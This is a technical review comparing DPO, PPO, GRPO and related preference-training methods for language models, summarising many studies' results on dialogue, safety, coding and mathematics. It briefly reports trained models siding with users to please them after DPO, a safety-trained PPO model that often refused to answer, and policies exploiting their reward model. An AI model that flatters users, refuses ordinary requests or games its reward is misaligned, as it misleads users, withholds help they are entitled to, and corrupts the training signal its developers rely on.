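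Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, also trace DPO's problems to the reference model. They argue that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if, for every pair,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

If this condition fails, even the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward makes the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. For example, suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 1% to the chosen response and 89% to the rejected one. If the chosen response's reward is one point higher and $\beta = 1$, that policy still makes the rejected response about 33 times as likely as the chosen one.

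However, the equivalence doesn't seem to require the condition. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy, so both methods produce a policy that prefers the rejected response. Yang and colleagues' analysis is more useful for showing that DPO's loss measures improvement over the reference model, so it can fall steadily while the policy still prefers the worse response.

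### Dialogue: PPO leads, but the judges are less sure

For a realistic test, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the current model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. A reward model not used in training scored the results. GPT-4 also compared each model's responses to 100 prompts with the SFT model's. It judged each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie.

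| Method | Evaluation reward | Wins over SFT | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58% | 29% | 13% |

PPO improved on SFT by more than twice as much as DPO did, as measured by the evaluation reward. The win rates are much closer, at 58% and 53%, and the gap is weak evidence of a real difference because each rate has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 prompts.

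Direct comparisons also favoured PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response on 42 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. Human judges preferred PPO 45% of the time and DPO 29%. Leaving out ties, GPT-4's result is 1.4 standard errors from an even split, and the human result is 1.9 if it also comes from 100 prompts. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed only 60% of the time. All the measures favour PPO, but the judges' verdicts alone wouldn't establish its lead.

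Both methods did worse with narrower data. When Xu and colleagues trained on only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, PPO's evaluation reward fell to 0.602 and DPO's fell to 0.544, barely above the SFT model's.

### Safety: a gap of 44 points that mostly closed

The most striking difference between DPO and PPO was on SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. To combine the labels, Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They measured safety and helpfulness with scoring models released by the dataset's creators. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a chatbot from the same creators, so a negative score means less helpful than Beaver.

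| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the first SFT model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
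| PPO after more SFT, on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

The comparison of 55.4% for DPO with 99.5% for PPO is fair in that both methods started from the same model and data, but 55.4% is not the best DPO can do. With a better starting model and filtered data, DPO reached 95.8%, the figure Xu and colleagues used in their final comparison.

Safety alone is a misleading measure here because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request. The last filtering step raised DPO's safety rate by 15 points but lowered its helpfulness by more than 5. Iterative DPO was slightly safer than PPO but much less helpful, so PPO's advantage on this dataset is that it was both safe and helpful.

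That advantage also depended on the data. When Xu and colleagues trained PPO without the pairs of two safe or two unsafe responses, its safety rate fell to 94.9% and its helpfulness to −8.04, both worse than DPO's. The reward model learned only about safety from the remaining pairs, and the PPO model often refused to answer. The result shows that PPO can do much worse than DPO when the reward model hasn't learned about helpfulness. It doesn't prove that DPO works better on such data, because DPO appears to have had a better starting model in this comparison.

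### PPO's score depends on how well someone tunes it

Xu and colleagues also measured how much three changes to PPO were worth:

- Advantage normalisation subtracts the average advantage in a batch and divides by the standard deviation, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't determine the size of the updates.
- A larger batch of responses makes each update less dependent on a few lucky or unlucky samples. They raised the batch from 64 responses to 512.
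- A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, instead of staying fixed as in ordinary PPO. This lets the policy travel further from the SFT model before the KL penalty holds it back.

The researchers added the changes one at a time. The coding columns show the share of programming exercises in the APPS dataset that a model solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Model | Dialogue reward | Introductory coding | Competition coding |
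|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, 16 points more than basic PPO but 10 points fewer than PPO with all three changes. A weak PPO baseline can therefore reverse a result in favour of an offline method. This is a reason to be wary of earlier studies that report only one PPO configuration, especially if PPO did no better than SFT.

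Poor tuning doesn't explain the dialogue results, though. Even basic PPO scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611, and the three changes together added only 0.012. Tuning seems to have mattered most on coding, where a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise.

A poor set-up can also hurt DPO's results. On CodeContest, a harder programming test, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved no problems, while the SFT model solved 15.2%. Xu and colleagues found that the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. This looks like a training run that collapsed, so it is weak evidence of how well DPO can do on code.

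### Data mattered more than the choice of method

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison and found smaller differences. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and used 11 tests in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They changed the preference data, training method, reward model and prompts separately, so readers can compare the size of each effect. The SFT model's average score was 56.8.

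| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 14 preference datasets instead of the worst, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| PPO instead of DPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| More mathematics and coding prompts during PPO | 62.8 | 62.4 |

The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored several aspects of each response separately. The worst was a set of user votes from Chatbot Arena. Training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The quality of the labels seemed to matter more than the quality of the responses. When Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback into subsets with responses from strong, middling and weak models, the average scores after DPO were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

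They compared DPO and PPO on five datasets, using the same labelled pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO had the higher average on all five, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The mean lead of 0.7 was statistically significant, but it combines quite different results:

| Category | PPO's average lead over DPO |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
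| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's lead in safety comes entirely from one dataset, the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. Both scores were far below the SFT model's. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. PPO's lead in coding is more consistent, appearing on all five datasets. Part of that lead is due to DPO lowering the SFT model's coding score, by 1.6 points on average, while PPO raised it by 1.3.

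PPO and DPO nearly tied in instruction following because PPO generally did better on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares responses, and DPO did better on IFEval, which tests whether responses meet exact constraints. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the first version. IFEval is the only other test in the category average, so PPO must have scored at least 3 points lower there.

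When Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for three passes over the prompts, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its IFEval score peaked after half a pass and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked after one. The longest run would have looked best on AlpacaEval 2 alone.

Better reward models improved PPO less than one might expect. Ivison and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model. The small reward model's choices raised the average on a subset of the tests by 5.8 points, and the large one's by 10.3. After PPO training, the difference between the two was only 0.6 points, mostly from GSM8K. Prompt choice mattered for narrow goals. With the large reward model and prompts from GSM8K's own training set, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. Online training can use such prompts without new labels, which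 ordinary DPO can't do.

Two details suggest that PPO's lead over DPO is fragile. The paper gives PPO's average on UltraFeedback as 62.2 in one place and 61.7 in another, for what it describes as the same set-up. If the difference comes from repeating the run, variation between runs is almost half as large as PPO's 1.2-point lead. Also, generating responses for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12 but lowered its average from 61.7 to 61.1, about level with DPO's 61.0.

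Larger batches had helped Xu and colleagues, who split each batch of 512 responses into four updates of 128. But Ivison and colleagues split theirs into eight updates of 64, so the last updates used responses from a noticeably older policy. This made training unstable at first, because the value model's predictions were also out of date. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that the policy and the value model may also need different batch sizes.

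Ivison and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for DPO and found that 0.01 worked best. Xu and colleagues reported dialogue results only for values from 0.05 to 0.2, so a weaker penalty might have narrowed the gap they found between DPO and PPO. DPO also trains much faster. On UltraFeedback, it took about 9 hours, while PPO took three days plus 10 hours for the reward model.

### DPO as a step before reinforcement learning

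*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted method for training on preferences. Developers now often follow it with online reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public data and code. The models go through three post-training stages: SFT, DPO and an online method based on GRPO. The online stage rewards correct mathematics, working code and responses that meet the prompt's constraints, and uses a language model to score general chat. It has no KL penalty, which the team found unnecessary.

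For the version that reasons before it answers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response in each preference pair, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. The labels rely on the assumption that the larger model's response is usually better, rather than on anyone's recorded preferences.

This set-up compares imitating the chosen responses with learning from pairs of better and worse ones. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, paired with the worse ones, raised it to 72.9. Filtering would have kept only the chosen responses, so it would probably have made this model worse.

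Ettinger and colleagues also tried leaving out the DPO stage:

| Training | Average on ten tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then online training | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, then online training | 74.1 | 82.3 |

Combining DPO with online training gave the best average score, although each score comes from a single run. DPO's lead over online training alone isn't evidence that DPO is the better algorithm, because the two stages used different data and rewards. Most of the ten tests measure reasoning, coding or knowledge rather than instruction following.

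On instruction following, DPO and online training helped most on different benchmarks. In the full training run, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 43.9% to 50.6%, and online training added only 1.5 points. The IFEval score fell slightly after DPO, then rose from 75.9 to 88.2 with online training, which directly rewarded the model for meeting constraints. DPO also raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1, so DPO's collapse on CodeContest in 2024 was not typical of its effect on coding.

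The DPO stage can have side effects that later training doesn't remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the online stage.

### Has GRPO replaced PPO as the comparison?

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the open-source community mostly gave up value models, also called critics, after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Recent comparisons with DPO also often use GRPO as the online method, and it is unclear whether their results would hold against PPO.

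In November 2026, Wei and colleagues reported more than 1,200 training runs comparing the two methods. Of these, 96 used language models, and the rest used simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. To isolate the effect of the value model, the researchers gave both methods the same training objective and changed only how each calculated advantages.

Their explanation is a trade-off between noise and bias. Each batch of responses gives an estimate of the direction in which the policy should change. A value model makes this estimate less noisy, but its mistakes can also push the estimate in the wrong direction. Larger batches reduce noise but can't correct a consistent mistake. If $c$ measures how closely the average estimate matches the true direction (1 is a perfect match), $\nu$ measures the noise and $B$ is the number of responses in a batch, then the expected match for one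 batch is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO had $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO had $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 64 responses per batch, PPO's match would be 0.50 and GRPO's 0.23. With 4,096, PPO's would be 0.79 and GRPO's 0.85. GRPO would overtake PPO at about 2,100 responses per batch.

The training runs followed this pattern. On math problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO equalled or beat every version of PPO. On longer tasks, where a model typed commands into a terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

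Longer tasks also favoured PPO in the control experiments. In the pendulum task, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its value model when episodes had 5 steps, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200.

Which method needed less computing time also depended on batch size. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU hours against 342). At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time.

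These runs used correct answers and passed tests as rewards, not people's preferences. The value models also saw information that the policy didn't, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Open-ended requests have no such solution, so a value model might help less in ordinary preference training. Each terminal result also comes from a single training run. Still, the batches of 64 and 512 in the 2024 studies fall in the range where the choice between PPO and GRPO could matter. If DPO ties with GRPO at a small batch size, it might still lose to PPO, and a comparison at one batch size wouldn't show this.

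## Does the gap come from the algorithm or from whose responses it trains on?

DPO and PPO differ both in their losses and in whose responses they learn from. Comparing the two methods directly can't show which difference matters, so researchers have tried changing one factor at a time. Most of their experiments suggest that the gap comes from training on fresh responses from the current model. Some suggest it comes from the separate reward model instead, and one recent study found almost no gap between the methods.

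The competing explanations imply different remedies:

| Explanation | What should close the gap |
|---|---|
| Coverage: the dataset lacks responses that the policy comes to produce | A fixed dataset that contains them |
| Data quality: the responses in the dataset are too poor | A fixed dataset of better responses |
| Freshness: the policy needs feedback on what it writes now | New responses during training, with the same loss |
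| Reward model: a separate model judges better than DPO's implicit reward | Offline training on that model's judgements |
| Pushing down: imitation alone doesn't make bad responses unlikely enough | A loss that also lowers their probability |

### The same loss with fresher responses

Lanchantin and colleagues tested most directly whether the freshness of the responses matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the DPO loss and varied how many updates passed before the model generating the responses received the latest weights. They also trained the same model with GRPO, always on fresh responses.

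On mathematics problems, a program checked the final answers, and each preference pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Refresh interval | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
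| Semi-online DPO | 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

For open-ended requests, they used 1,000 prompts from real users and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B. Each pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. Two judges, GPT-4o and an older version of GPT-4, evaluated the results:

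| Training | Refresh interval | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
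| GRPO | Every update | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The column headings in the paper's own version of this table appear to be in the wrong order. The order here matches the GPT-4o scores that the paper repeats elsewhere.)

Offline DPO improved on the starting model in all seven columns, but its gain was about half of online DPO's in six of them and about a quarter in the other. Online DPO and GRPO have very different losses, yet their scores differed by less than a point on each mathematics test. On the chat tests, online DPO led in three columns and GRPO in one. So in this experiment, how fresh the responses were mattered much more than which of the two losses was used.

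Lanchantin and colleagues also tried averaging the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response, adding an SFT term for the chosen response, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses. None of these changes to the loss made a substantial difference on mathematics.

The responses didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, refreshing the generating model every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after each one. On chat prompts, intervals of 5 and 10 worked well, apart from a weak Arena-Hard score from GPT-4o at 10, but an interval of 100 made training unstable. One pass through the 1,000 chat prompts took only 32 updates, so at that interval the same model generated the responses for about three passes.

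One likely benefit of fresh responses on mathematics is that they make harder problems usable for training. A problem gives DPO a preference pair only if the sampled responses include both a correct and an incorrect one, so offline training can't use a problem that the starting model always fails. In online training, the improving policy may eventually solve that problem once, which makes it usable.

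### The coverage argument

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the handicap of a fixed dataset through coverage. The argument has four steps:

1. DPO's loss doesn't limit the probability of a response that appears in no pair, as in Xu and colleagues' example with three responses.
2. To limit it, the dataset would have to cover the responses of every possible policy, which is called global coverage.
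3. An online method calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the policy drifts towards something the reference model rarely writes, the penalty rises, even if the dataset contains nothing similar.
4. The preference data then only need to cover policies that stay reasonably close to the reference model.

A short calculation shows what "reasonably close" means. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The reference model has no KL penalty, so its objective is at least 0. Any other policy scores at most $R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. A policy can therefore beat the reference model only if

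$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 1, so a policy that always gives the same response can stay within it only if the reference model gives that response at least 37% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 10, and the reference model can give that response as rarely as once in 22,000 attempts. Online training with a weak penalty therefore needs a reward model that is accurate for some very unusual responses.

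Song and colleagues also modified DPO by adding a KL penalty computed on newly generated, unlabelled responses. This version beat ordinary DPO, so new responses can help even without labels.

### More coverage was not enough

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested coverage by giving an offline method the responses from an online run. They used small T5 models with 770 million parameters, and a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters supplied the true preferences. The loss was IPO, which moves the difference between two log-probability ratios towards a fixed target $m$:

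$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - m\right)^2.$$

The offline version trained on existing pairs with golden labels. The online version used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model, which then labelled the policy's new responses. Both versions therefore got all their preference information from the same dataset.

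The online version had the higher peak win rate on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Tuning can't easily explain this, because the online version used one set of hyperparameters while the offline results pooled several. But all the prompts came from the training set, so the experiment doesn't show how either version handles new prompts.

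Tang and colleagues then saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from the online run. Training on them in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Training on the same pairs in random order was little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. Shuffling the pairs slightly did not hurt performance, but shuffling them more reduced it sharply.

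With the random order, the comparisons no longer match what the policy generates at each stage of training. Early on, it trains on comparisons between polished responses that it would almost never generate, and near the end it trains on comparisons between crude ones that it has stopped generating.

This is strong evidence that order matters, because the online and shuffled runs used identical responses and labels. It is weaker evidence that coverage doesn't matter, because the golden model labeled the ordinary offline run's data, while the less accurate proxy labeled the saved responses. The worse labels might have hidden a benefit from better coverage.

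### Better responses were not enough either

If offline methods did poorly only because the original responses were poor, they should do well with better ones. Tang and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model.

In offline theory, the ideal solution should improve on the policy that wrote the data, but here the trained model was much worse. Tang and colleagues suggest that the theory fails because it assumes the data-writing policy gives every response some probability. Another, simpler explanation is that a pair of excellent responses shows which one is slightly better, but not what makes both better than the SFT model's usual response. If that usual response never appears in a pair, the loss doesn't directly lower its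 probability.

This agrees with Ivison and colleagues' finding that preference data from strong models worked no better for DPO than data from middling ones. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it did help to use data that resembled the starting policy's own responses, which imitates the beginning of an online run. Olmo 3 is a partial exception because its DPO pairs came entirely from other models, but the two responses in each pair contrasted much more clearly than in pairs from a single strong policy.

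### A policy can rank well and write badly

DPO and IPO train a policy to rank responses, in the hope that it will then write better ones. Tang and colleagues found little connection between ranking well and writing well. Their offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while their online policies ranked slightly under half correctly but wrote better responses.

An accuracy below 50% can be harmless. Suppose the dataset says that A is better than B, and the policy learns to write a new response, E, that is better than both. If A's probability falls from 25% to 0.1% and B's falls from 25% to 0.2%, the policy now ranks the pair incorrectly, but this matters little because it writes A or B only three times in a thousand.

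The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell during training in all the experiments, most clearly in the offline ones, as probability moved to responses outside the preference pairs.

In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on held-out pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset that Xu and colleagues also used, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. As DPO moved the model further from the reference model, accuracy on held-out human preferences kept rising, but the win rate peaked and then fell. A developer who chose a checkpoint by held-out accuracy would have trained for too long. With GRPO, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together throughout the range they tested.

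Suitable settings can avoid most of the decline. In the DPO run for which He and colleagues report training costs, the win rate reached 84.7% and finished at 84.4%.

They also tested the implicit reward on the current policy's own responses. At five points during training, they sampled two responses from the policy for each of 1,000 prompts and measured how often the implicit reward agreed with GPT-5.2 about which was better. Agreement was highest at the first checkpoint (60.3%) and had dropped to 54.6% by the end. We would expect this drop from the coverage argument, but the two responses may also have become more alike and therefore harder to rank. Testing a separate reward model on the same pairs would have distinguished these possibilities.

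He and colleagues also saw the ranking accuracy of online methods fall below 50% on human preference pairs as KL divergence grew. They take this as a sign that the policies were exploiting their reward model, while Tang and colleagues attribute low accuracy to the changing responses that an online policy learns from. The example with A, B and E shows why accuracy on old pairs can't distinguish these interpretations. To tell them apart, a judge would have to compare the responses that the policy now writes.

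### When does freshness matter most?

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, separated the use of new responses from the use of a negative gradient, which explicitly lowers the probability of some responses. The usual methods fall into four groups:

| | Only raises probabilities | Also pushes some down |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | Filtering, RWR | DPO, IPO |
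| New responses | Repeated filtering, online RWR | PPO, REINFORCE |

They first used artificial tasks with a known true reward. In one, the best response was the shortest, which the starting model rarely wrote, and PPO reached short responses faster when it trained on fresher samples. In another, the best length was the average in the data, about what the starting model already produced, and fresher samples made almost no difference. The benefit was largest when they also skewed the preference data by cutting 95% of its responses to much shorter lengths.

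So fresh responses matter most when the policy must change a lot from the starting model. While learning to produce unusual responses, it generates intermediate text of kinds that are rare in both the starting model's outputs and the dataset, and only new samples can provide feedback on that text. If good responses are already common, a fixed sample includes plenty of them.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on realistic preferences from AlpacaFarm, using REINFORCE and an online version of RWR, and reward was again higher when the samples were more recent. But reusing a sample wasn't always harmful. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because of its clipping. Repeated best-of-n training, which has no clipping, improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many.

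Among methods that used only fixed responses, those with a negative gradient generally did better. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence that each method effectively minimises. Imitation trains the model to cover all the good responses at once, so probability moves slowly. Methods with a negative gradient can instead concentrate probability on a few good responses. In AlpacaFarm's own results, DPO beat filtering by ten points on the same kind of pairs, which fits this account. New responses and negative gradients also had separate benefits, so a method gained from having both.

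### Is judging easier than writing?

In all the experiments where the reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, it is unclear why using a reward model should help. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do, and sampling from the policy adds none.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging responses is often simpler to learn than writing them. Recognising a good summary may take only a few features, while producing one requires hundreds of correct choices in a row. Online training first fits a simple judge to the preference data, then trains a policy to score well with that judge. This rules out policies that fit the preference pairs but don't correspond to any simple judge. DPO searches policies directly, without this restriction, so it needs more data to find a good one.

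Two experiments tested this theory on summarisation, where online DPO normally beat offline DPO, by removing the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. In the first, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which made writing about as easy as judging. In the second, the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which made judging about as hard as writing because a judge would effectively have to know that summary. Online training lost its advantage in both cases. These results support the theory better than a simple comparison of online and offline training could, because the theory predicted where the gap would disappear. But both changes also made the tasks unusual in other ways. For instance, a two-word summary leaves the policy much less room to drift away from its data.

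Zhang and colleagues give a formal version of the data argument. If a learner chooses among $N$ possible judges after seeing $n$ preference pairs, and one of the judges is correct, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\text{error} \le \frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The error is a squared distance between the learned and true preference probabilities. With $\delta = 0.05$, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about 3,400 pairs for a million candidates and 6,100 for a trillion. Neural networks don't choose from a finite list, so the formula is only a guide to how flexibility increases the need for data.

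Zhang and colleagues trained DPO's implicit reward and a separate reward model on random labels to show that the implicit reward is more flexible. The implicit reward memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the separate model did no better than chance. This result probably overstates the difference in what the two can represent. The implicit reward adds up changes over hundreds of tokens, so the same learning rate may change it much faster. A reward model with 1.4 billion trainable parameters might also memorise the labels if it trained for longer or at a higher learning rate.

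### How much does the separate reward model explain?

Zhang and colleagues describe the separate reward model as a key reason why iterative DPO beats offline DPO. Their method, DP3O, is meant to provide the same benefit without new responses. It trains a reward model on the dataset, then trains the language model with DPO on both that model's probabilities and the original labels. If the reward model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of being better, averaging this equally with the label's 100% makes the target 80%. The loss is then lowest when the difference in implicit reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, whereas with the original labels alone it keeps falling as the difference grows.

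Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, with a larger model defining the true preferences. Together, the results allow a comparison of new responses and better judgements. The win rate is the average of two, one against the SFT model's responses and one against the dataset's chosen responses:

| Responses | Training signal | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original labels (DPO) | 63.26% |
| Fixed | Original labels and reward model's probabilities (DP3O) | 67.95% |
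| New | Labels from the policy's implicit reward | 66.76% |
| New | Labels from the separate reward model (iterative DPO) | 72.69% |
| New | Probabilities from the separate reward model | 74.25% |

Using a separate reward model without new responses added 4.7 points, using new responses without a separate reward model added 3.5, and using both added between 9.4 and 11.0. Both therefore seem to matter. DP3O closed only half of the gap to iterative DPO, although the abstract describes their performance as comparable. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO.

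The experiment still doesn't completely isolate the effect of new responses. Iterative DPO generated eight responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst, while the fixed dataset had only two responses per prompt, so part of the benefit may come from the clearer contrast. The set-up also suited the reward model, because the true preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the same form used for the reward model.

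Poor labels could reverse the advantage. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO reached 37.6%. Iterative training had repeatedly reinforced the reward model's mistakes. DP3O did best at both noise levels, with 59.6% and 39.9%.

Tang and colleagues' shuffled run trained on the same responses as the online run, with labels from a separate preference model, but still fell well short of it on three of the four datasets. This result is hard to reconcile with giving the reward model most of the credit. A good preference model evidently helps more when it labels responses the policy is currently generating.

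### Closing the gap without full online training

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) offers a different explanation, from behavioural economics. Prospect theory describes how people misjudge probabilities, typically by giving too much weight to extreme outcomes. Given a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100, for example, people might act as if the chances were 50% and 30%. Liu and colleagues argue that training should sample each response as often as people feel the model would produce it. Fresh responses come closer to this than old ones. Liu and colleagues also prove that PPO's clipping is a special case of their correction for people's bias.

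The practical method makes two changes to an existing loss. It regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy, and it clips each token's probability ratio before calculating the loss, with different upper and lower limits. For instruction following with Llama 3 8B, ordinary online training had a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times that of offline training. With these changes, training on the same offline data closed the gap and ran up to six times faster. On mathematics, GRPO with these changes could collect new responses up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

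The method's success only weakly supports the psychology behind it. Liu and colleagues assume that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes, and the training results don't test this. A moving reference model and clipping could also help for reasons unrelated to that psychology. In Xu and colleagues' study, a moving reference model improved PPO on coding, and clipping can stop unusual tokens from dominating an update. The method also requires the starting model to already give the offline data a high average probability per token. The data therefore resemble what the model would write anyway, which makes the method less of an exception to the importance of on-policy data.

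Ultra-DPO does use new responses, but no separate reward model. It continues ordinary DPO on human preferences while the policy also generates responses and scores them with its own implicit reward. If $\beta_1$ is the coefficient in the DPO loss, $\beta_2$ the KL coefficient for new responses and $\lambda$ the weight of the extra term, that term adds the following to the gradient:

$$\lambda\,(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

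When $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, the term reinforces responses that the policy already makes more likely than the reference model does. When $\beta_1$ is smaller, the term pulls the policy back towards the reference model. He and colleagues found that reinforcement worked better and that the pull back held the policy too close to where it started. This result fits poorly with the coverage argument, since Song and colleagues had improved DPO by penalising distance from the reference model on new responses. The best direction may depend on how strongly the DPO part already restrains the policy.

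On HH-RLHF, Ultra-DPO won 87.8% of comparisons with the SFT model and DPO won 84.3%, but Ultra-DPO took about 49% more computing time. Reinforcing its own preferences also made training fragile. Training was stable with $\lambda = 0.03$, but with 0.05 the win rate reached 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and with 0.10 it finished at 2.2%.

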